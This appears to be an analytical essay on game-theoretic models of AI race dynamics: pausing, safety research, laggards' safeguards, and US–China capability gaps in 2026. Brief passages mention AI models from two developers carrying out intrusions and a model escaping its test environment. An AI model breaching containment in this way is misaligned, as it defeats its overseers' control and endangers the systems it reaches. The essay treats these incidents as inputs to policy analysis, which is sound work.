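Suppose a catastrophe would be twice as bad for each state as a safe win is good, so that *C* is 2. With no lead, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, so the outcome depends on trust. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. With a lead of 0.4, the leader still pauses, but the laggard races because it has almost no chance of winning otherwise.

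In this illustration, a moderate lead makes a joint pause most likely. A larger lead is still safer than both developers racing. With a lead of 0.4, a laggard that races while the leader pauses wins only 22% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 3%, compared with 15% if both race.

The laggard behaves this way because it has little to lose, since it gets nothing if the leader wins safely. When the prize is split more evenly, both states' thresholds fall. If the loser gets 30% of what the winner gets, and the lead is 0.4, the laggard pauses alongside the leader when *C* is above about 1.17. A leader that wants its rival to join a pause could therefore offer it a share of the benefits.

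A state that "pauses" in this model keeps developing the technology with full precautions. It gives up only the small advantage of racing, so it can still win. A leader that stopped work altogether would be much more exposed. The 15% figure is an assumption based on surveys of researchers, whose estimates vary widely. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

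### An experiment on being ahead and behind

If falling behind gives a developer a reason to take risks, people who fall behind in a laboratory race might take risks too. The closest test so far is Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, in which an unsafe step moved a participant 1.5 times as far as a safe one. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe steps the winner had taken, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

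Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that participants would choose the safe step more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants took unsafe steps about equally often in the two groups.

The exploratory link between position and risk-taking depends on the regression model. In a simple model, participants who were further ahead chose the unsafe step slightly more often, though the estimate isn't clearly different from zero. A fuller model lets the effect of position vary with what both participants did in the previous round, and adding up its coefficients gives four different estimates.

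| Choices in the previous round | Change in the log-odds of an unsafe choice for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 |
| Participant safe, rival unsafe | −0.078 |
| Participant unsafe, rival safe | +0.170 |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 |

When both participants had just chosen the safe step, each additional step ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the participant's first-round choice. After a participant's own unsafe step, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice rise with the lead. The experiment therefore gives limited support to the claim that a lead makes people careful, and mostly for people who were already being careful.

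Winners also took more unsafe steps on average than losers. This is unsurprising, since unsafe steps were faster, but it obscures how being behind affects a participant's caution. Participants may have fallen behind because they were careful. Similarly, an AI company may be ahead partly because it took fewer precautions earlier.

The rival's behaviour predicts choices better than position does. In the simple regression that also controls for first-round choices, the odds of an unsafe step were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just taken one. The link is weaker (p = 0.057) in a regression of the preregistered type. Still, it fits Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion that a leader's restraint depends on what it expects from its rival.

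### What developers promise and do

The safety index found that some developers now make their position on pausing depend on what competitors do. The models suggest that different forms of this condition would have different effects.

A developer might make its promise to pause conditional on having a significant lead. This is sensible for a single company, because a leader one month ahead can delay the most capable technology by only one month before a rival passes it. But if every developer adopted the same rule, it would apply to at most one of them. It would apply to none when the leading developers were close together, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts the least safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a very long lead could also make the developer regret the promise, because keeping it would mean giving up more profit.

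A developer might instead promise to hold back for as long as its rivals do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can sustain a slowdown this way if a race would leave both worse off. Both hold back until one breaks the arrangement, and then both race forever, so the threat of a race deters each firm from defecting. Each firm must also be able to recognise a violation, which is difficult if companies disagree about what counts as slowing down.

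A third kind of clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The clause contains the threat but no offer to slow down, so it gives rivals less reason to hold back. It may even weaken the developer's own restraint, because a release by the least careful company can free the developer from its commitments.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 people signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

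We can learn little from these companies' support for a general slowdown about how a lead affects a developer's willingness to slow down, because leaders and laggards may both have reasons to support one. Musk's AI company used the least compute of the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, and it is not obviously a leader in capability either. His support still fits the models, since a laggard gains when the leader slows down and lets it catch up.

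Several other explanations are at least as plausible:

- The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became known in July, before Amodei's call. They may have convinced executives that the danger was greater than they had thought. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the effective hazard went up while the lead stayed the same.
- Employees may have pushed for it. Fudenberg and Koh's reference for the open letter describes the signatories as 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies and dates the letter to July. A company that fears losing its researchers has a reason to listen to them whether or not it is ahead.
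- Established companies may want rules that newcomers would struggle to meet. Critics of government intervention have warned that it could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

A company can also publicly support a slowdown without giving up much. An actual pause is better evidence of willingness to slow down, because it uses up lead time, but a pause after an accident may have little to do with a lead. A company whose model has escaped its test environment needs to repair that environment before it can safely continue, however close its rivals are. It may also fear lawsuits or new regulation, or have a technical problem that would have delayed the next model anyway.

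Comparing several pauses would help separate these explanations. If leads matter, a developer should be more willing to pause when it is further ahead, and should resume work when a rival gets close. If accidents matter more, pauses should follow incidents at both leading and trailing developers, and end when the faults are fixed. Researchers would need to know how far apart the developers' unreleased models were during each pause, but companies mostly keep that information private.

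## What the models jointly predict when gaps widen or shrink

The gap between developers affects the leader's willingness to slow down, how much safety research the industry publishes, and how well the laggards guard their own models. In the running example, a wider gap improves some of these and worsens others. A, B and C again hold 36, 33 and 31 units of resources in the narrow gap and 60, 30 and 10 in the wide one.

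| | Narrow gap | Wide gap | Effect of widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation, such as published research | 10 | 15 | Up |
| Safety work with a private return | 22.0 | 25.3 | Up a little |
| Best-shot, where one solution is enough | 7.75 to 9 | 7.5 or 15 | Up or down |
| Weakest link, such as safeguards | 7.75 | 2.5, or 3.5 if A gives C cash | Down |
| Leader's restraint | no figure | no figure | Depends on what a lead is worth |

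The figures are illustrative, and only the change along each row is meaningful, not the differences between rows.

### Why the signs differ

A different developer determines the outcome under each rule. Suppose one unit of resources moves from C to A in the wide gap. Under summation, only A contributes, and it spends a quarter of its endowment on research, so research rises by a quarter of a unit. Under the weakest-link rule, C sets the common level of safeguards by spending a quarter of its endowment on them, so safeguards fall by a quarter of a unit. If the unit came from B instead, research would rise by the same amount and safeguards would not change.

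A private return weakens the effect, because every developer then does some safety work for its own benefit. Under best-shot, the endowments narrow down who might do the work but don't determine who does. The wide gap therefore allows both the highest and lowest levels in that row.

Restraint depends on the capability gap, which the endowments do not include. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to a finish line, a longer lead makes the leader more careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the lead itself earns money, a longer lead can make the leader less willing to slow down.

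### Combining research with its adoption

Safety research does little good if the least careful developer ignores it. One simple way to combine the two is:

overall safety = R^θ × M^(1−θ)

Here *R* is the summation level of research, *M* is the weakest-link level of safeguards, and θ is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how much research matters. This θ is unrelated to the safety tax in Jensen and colleagues' model. Because *R* and *M* are multiplied, neither has any value without the other.

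Widening the gap multiplies research by 1.5 and divides safeguards by 3.1. Overall safety falls from 8.8 to 6.1 when θ is 0.5, but rises from 9.5 to 10.5 when θ is 0.8. Widening the gap increases overall safety only if θ exceeds about 0.74.

That threshold depends heavily on how the developers' resources differ and on whether A helps C. The table compares each version of the wide gap with the narrow gap's 10 units of research and 7.75 units of safeguards.

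| Version of the wide gap | Research | Safeguards | Safer than the narrow gap if θ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 15 | 2.5 | 0.74 |
| A gives C 4 units of cash | 14 | 3.5 | 0.70 |
| A pays 7.5 units for C's safeguards | 13.1 | 7.5 | 0.11 |
| A has 60 units, B and C have 20 each | 15 | 5 | 0.52 |

A leader that pays for a laggard's safeguards gives up a little research and removes most of the harm the gap causes. The last row shows that a rich leader isn't the main problem. A is as rich there as in the first row, but safeguards are twice as high because nobody is as poor as C was.

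Widening the gap further also becomes harder to justify. Once A alone pays for research, moving another unit from C to A raises overall safety only if θ exceeds A's share of the two developers' combined endowment. In the wide gap, that share is 60/70, or about 0.86.

A wide gap does less harm if careful developers can partly make up for careless ones. When the harmonic mean replaces the strict minimum, safeguards fall only from 3.32 to 2.25, and the threshold drops to about 0.49.

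The research and safeguard levels come from two games solved separately, so each developer can spend its full endowment twice, once on research and once on safeguards. A real developer has to fund both from one budget. If each developer divides a single endowment between private use, research and safeguards, and all three reach the best equilibrium, the threshold for θ is about 0.68. At that value, widening the gap raises research from 6.4 units to 10.9 and lowers safeguards from 3.0 to 1.0. The threshold is lower than 0.74 because A no longer has to match a high level of safeguards and can put what it saves into research.

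Nobody knows the value of θ, and it probably differs between dangers. Incident reports could give a rough estimate. If most failures happen at developers that hadn't applied a known remedy, adoption is the bottleneck and θ is low. If most happen because no remedy exists, θ is high.

### Four combinations of gaps

The resource gap and the capability gap can each widen or shrink, which gives four cases.

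| Resource gap | Capability gap | Published research | Laggards' safeguards | Leader's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widens | Widens | Rises | Weaker, but on less dangerous models | More likely alone if one breakthrough decides the race; harder to agree jointly |
| Widens | Shrinks | Rises, unless racing absorbs the money | Weaker, on dangerous models | Less likely alone; easier to agree jointly |
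| Shrinks | Widens | Falls or stays the same | Affordable, but laggards are tempted to cut corners | As in the first row |
| Shrinks | Shrinks | Falls or stays the same | Affordable, if developers coordinate | As in the second row |

Both gaps widen when the richest developer turns its money into better models and keeps its methods to itself. The laggards then spend less on safeguards, but this matters less while their models are too weak to do serious harm. More of the danger comes from the leader. Roussel and colleagues found that a laggard far behind has little reason to join the leader in a pause.

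The resource gap can widen while the capability gap shrinks if laggards learn to copy the leader cheaply. This is the worst of the four cases for safeguards, because a developer that can't afford much security or testing now has a model worth stealing or misusing. The prediction of more research is less certain, because a leader with a close rival may spend its extra money on speed, a possibility the voluntary provision game doesn't include. But the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model gives up less by letting a close rival catch up, so a joint slowdown is easier to start.

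The third case could follow a discovery by one of several equally rich companies, or heavy investment in laggards that haven't yet used the money to build better models. In the example, research falls from 15 to 10 if the gap shrinks from wide to narrow. C can now afford 7.75 units of safeguards, but a developer desperate to catch up may not buy them. This case is unlikely to last, since the laggards should eventually build better models with their money.

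When both gaps shrink, safeguards can reach their highest level, but only if the developers settle on the best of many equilibria. No developer can slow down alone for long without losing first place, so a reliable agreement would help most in this case.

### Changes of lead among the top developers

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. From February 2024 to mid-2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

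These figures describe models rather than companies, so they overstate how often one company overtakes another. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro directly follows its o3 on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, but OpenAI didn't lose its lead by replacing its own best model.

The leaders were still close together in the autumn of 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied just below them with 166 points. This was the closest Gemini had come to the frontier since February.

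### How far behind the laggards are

Open-weight models are further behind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months.

The four-month estimate may be too low. The test counts an open-weight model as having caught up if its score is statistically indistinguishable from the older frontier model's, and the lag grows to six months if its estimated score has to be strictly higher. The average gap was eight points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that the leading closed developers don't always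 release their best models.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so comparisons between the United States and China cover much of the same gap. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range 4 to 14). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the American government, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model, released in June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025.

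Government and independent testers have tested cyber skills separately, meaning the ability to find and exploit software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October.

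| Comparison with the frontier | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general | January to May | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | April | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, general | June | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber | July | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber | October | 6 to 7 months |

The rows use different tests, so the table doesn't show a trend. It suggests that the lag stayed between four and eight months for most of the year.

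### Readings that the gap has closed

Other reports describe a much smaller gap. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on the LiveBench benchmark by October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

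When scores are high, a small percentage difference between them can hide a long lag. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. DeepSeek's score is 3% lower, but its shortfall from a perfect score is 14% larger.

The choice of test affects the measured gap even more. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a public mathematics contest. On a software task that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks made its model look about two months behind, rather than eight.

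Results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, were also mixed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at front-end coding, which unsettled officials who had counted on a lead of six to twelve months. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind on cyber tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

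The gap may have widened late in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported a forecast in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, because the United States had restricted their developers' access to rented chips and American companies had made their models harder to copy. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model then scored 47 and the best American one 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese scores slightly, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with those from earlier months.

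### Which case 2025 and 2026 resemble

The gap between the American leaders and the Chinese laggards looks most like the second case, in which resources diverge and capabilities converge. However, "converge" is too strong a word for much of the evidence. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

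Revenue has diverged quickly. CAISI reports that Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and had doubled its revenue every year since 2022. Anthropic's revenue was about 7 times Z.ai's in 2024 and 44 times in 2025. Over the same period, the lag in capability changed by a few months at most.

Copying helps explain the contrast. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Three American security agencies said in September that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models this way, The Korea Times reports, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. If chip restrictions and defences against distillation push the laggards back, the industry will move towards the first case, in which both gaps widen.

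The prediction about laggards' safeguards fits the evidence reasonably well. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations either. These models are capable enough for weak safeguards to matter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

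Laggards may have weaker safeguards for reasons other than a lack of resources, however. A company that releases its model's weights knows that users can remove the safeguards, so it has less reason to build good ones, however rich it is. GLM-5.2 was also harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, so laggards with broadly similar resources differ in how careful they are.

The five American developers are closer to the fourth case. They are similar in capability, but Epoch AI's estimates of their compute are too uncertain to show whether their resource gap is shrinking.

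A developer's restraint depends on which rival it has in mind. An American company that slows down alone may lose first place to another American company within weeks. If all the American companies slowed down together, the relevant lead would be their lead of several months over China. Dario Amodei made this argument in September, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

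Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead is enough and got no clear answer. Judging from their policies, Qian thinks the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. If so, restraint wouldn't increase with the lead, because the lead that people consider sufficient would increase too. A developer or government could prevent this by naming a sufficient lead in advance and keeping to it.

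### Tests that could prove the predictions wrong

Under the summation model, if the richest developer's share of the industry's money and staff time rises well beyond its rivals', the share of those resources that the industry spends on published safety research should rise too, with the richest developer providing most of it. The prediction would be wrong if the share spent on safety research stayed flat or fell while the resource gap clearly widened.

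Rivals' reactions would help show which version of the model is right. When one developer unexpectedly publishes more safety research, other contributors should cut theirs by three quarters of the increase under the pure public good model. With the private return in the running example, they should cut it by less than a fifth of the increase. If they publish more, the first developer's research probably complements their own. The increase has to be unexpected because a new danger that everyone notices would lead all of them to do more at once.

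A sudden gain in wealth is a natural test of whether money or priorities limit a laggard's safeguards. Z.ai sold shares to the public in January 2026, and its market value rose from $7 billion to about $65 billion by July. If lack of money was holding its safeguards back, CAISI's tests should find clear improvements in the models Z.ai trained after the sale. No improvement would suggest that priorities matter more. GLM-5.2 came out only five months after the sale, so a later model would make a better test.

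A record of developers' pauses could also distinguish the restraint models. Longer pauses by developers with longer leads would support Armstrong and colleagues' model. If developers with long leads kept going while closely matched ones slowed down together, that would support Fudenberg and Koh's model. If pauses were unrelated to leads, that would be evidence against both models. The lead has to be measured before the pause, because pausing shortens it.

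### What could mislead these tests

There are very few developers. Five companies can be ranked by safety spending in 120 ways. If that ranking matches their ranking by wealth exactly, or with only one neighbouring pair swapped, a match that close would happen by chance less than one time in twenty. Any looser match would happen by chance more often than that. Following the same companies over several years would help, but a company's decisions in one year are closely tied to its decisions the year before.

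Growth in total resources can raise research spending as much as a widening gap does. In the example, research spending would rise from 10 to 15 units in either case, if growth took total resources from 100 to 150 units and every developer kept its share from the narrow gap. Spending on safeguards would differ, rising from 7.75 to 11.6 with growth but falling to 2.5 with a wider gap. Measuring both kinds of spending is therefore much more informative than measuring either alone. Dividing spending by total resources removes the effect of growth on research.

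New laws can also raise a laggard's safety spending when its wealth hasn't changed. Comparing developers that a rule covers with those it doesn't can help separate the effect of the rule from that of wealth. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk and apparently leaves out open ones. Closed and open developers differ in many other ways, so a simple comparison would be weak evidence. A better test would be whether the difference in their safety spending changed after the framework began.

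Incidents may be the hardest problem, because they change what developers believe about the danger. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became known in July 2026, the same month that Kimi K3 made the American lead look shorter. Several chief executives then called for a slower pace. The incidents may have outweighed the seemingly shorter lead, or the lead may never have mattered much.

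A better comparison would use one incident that all developers learn about on the same day. If leads affect restraint, developers at different distances from their nearest rival should react differently to the same news. Researchers would also have to separate deliberate pauses from forced ones. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Z.ai delayed its releases because it couldn't get enough chips, and to outsiders, such a delay looks much like caution.
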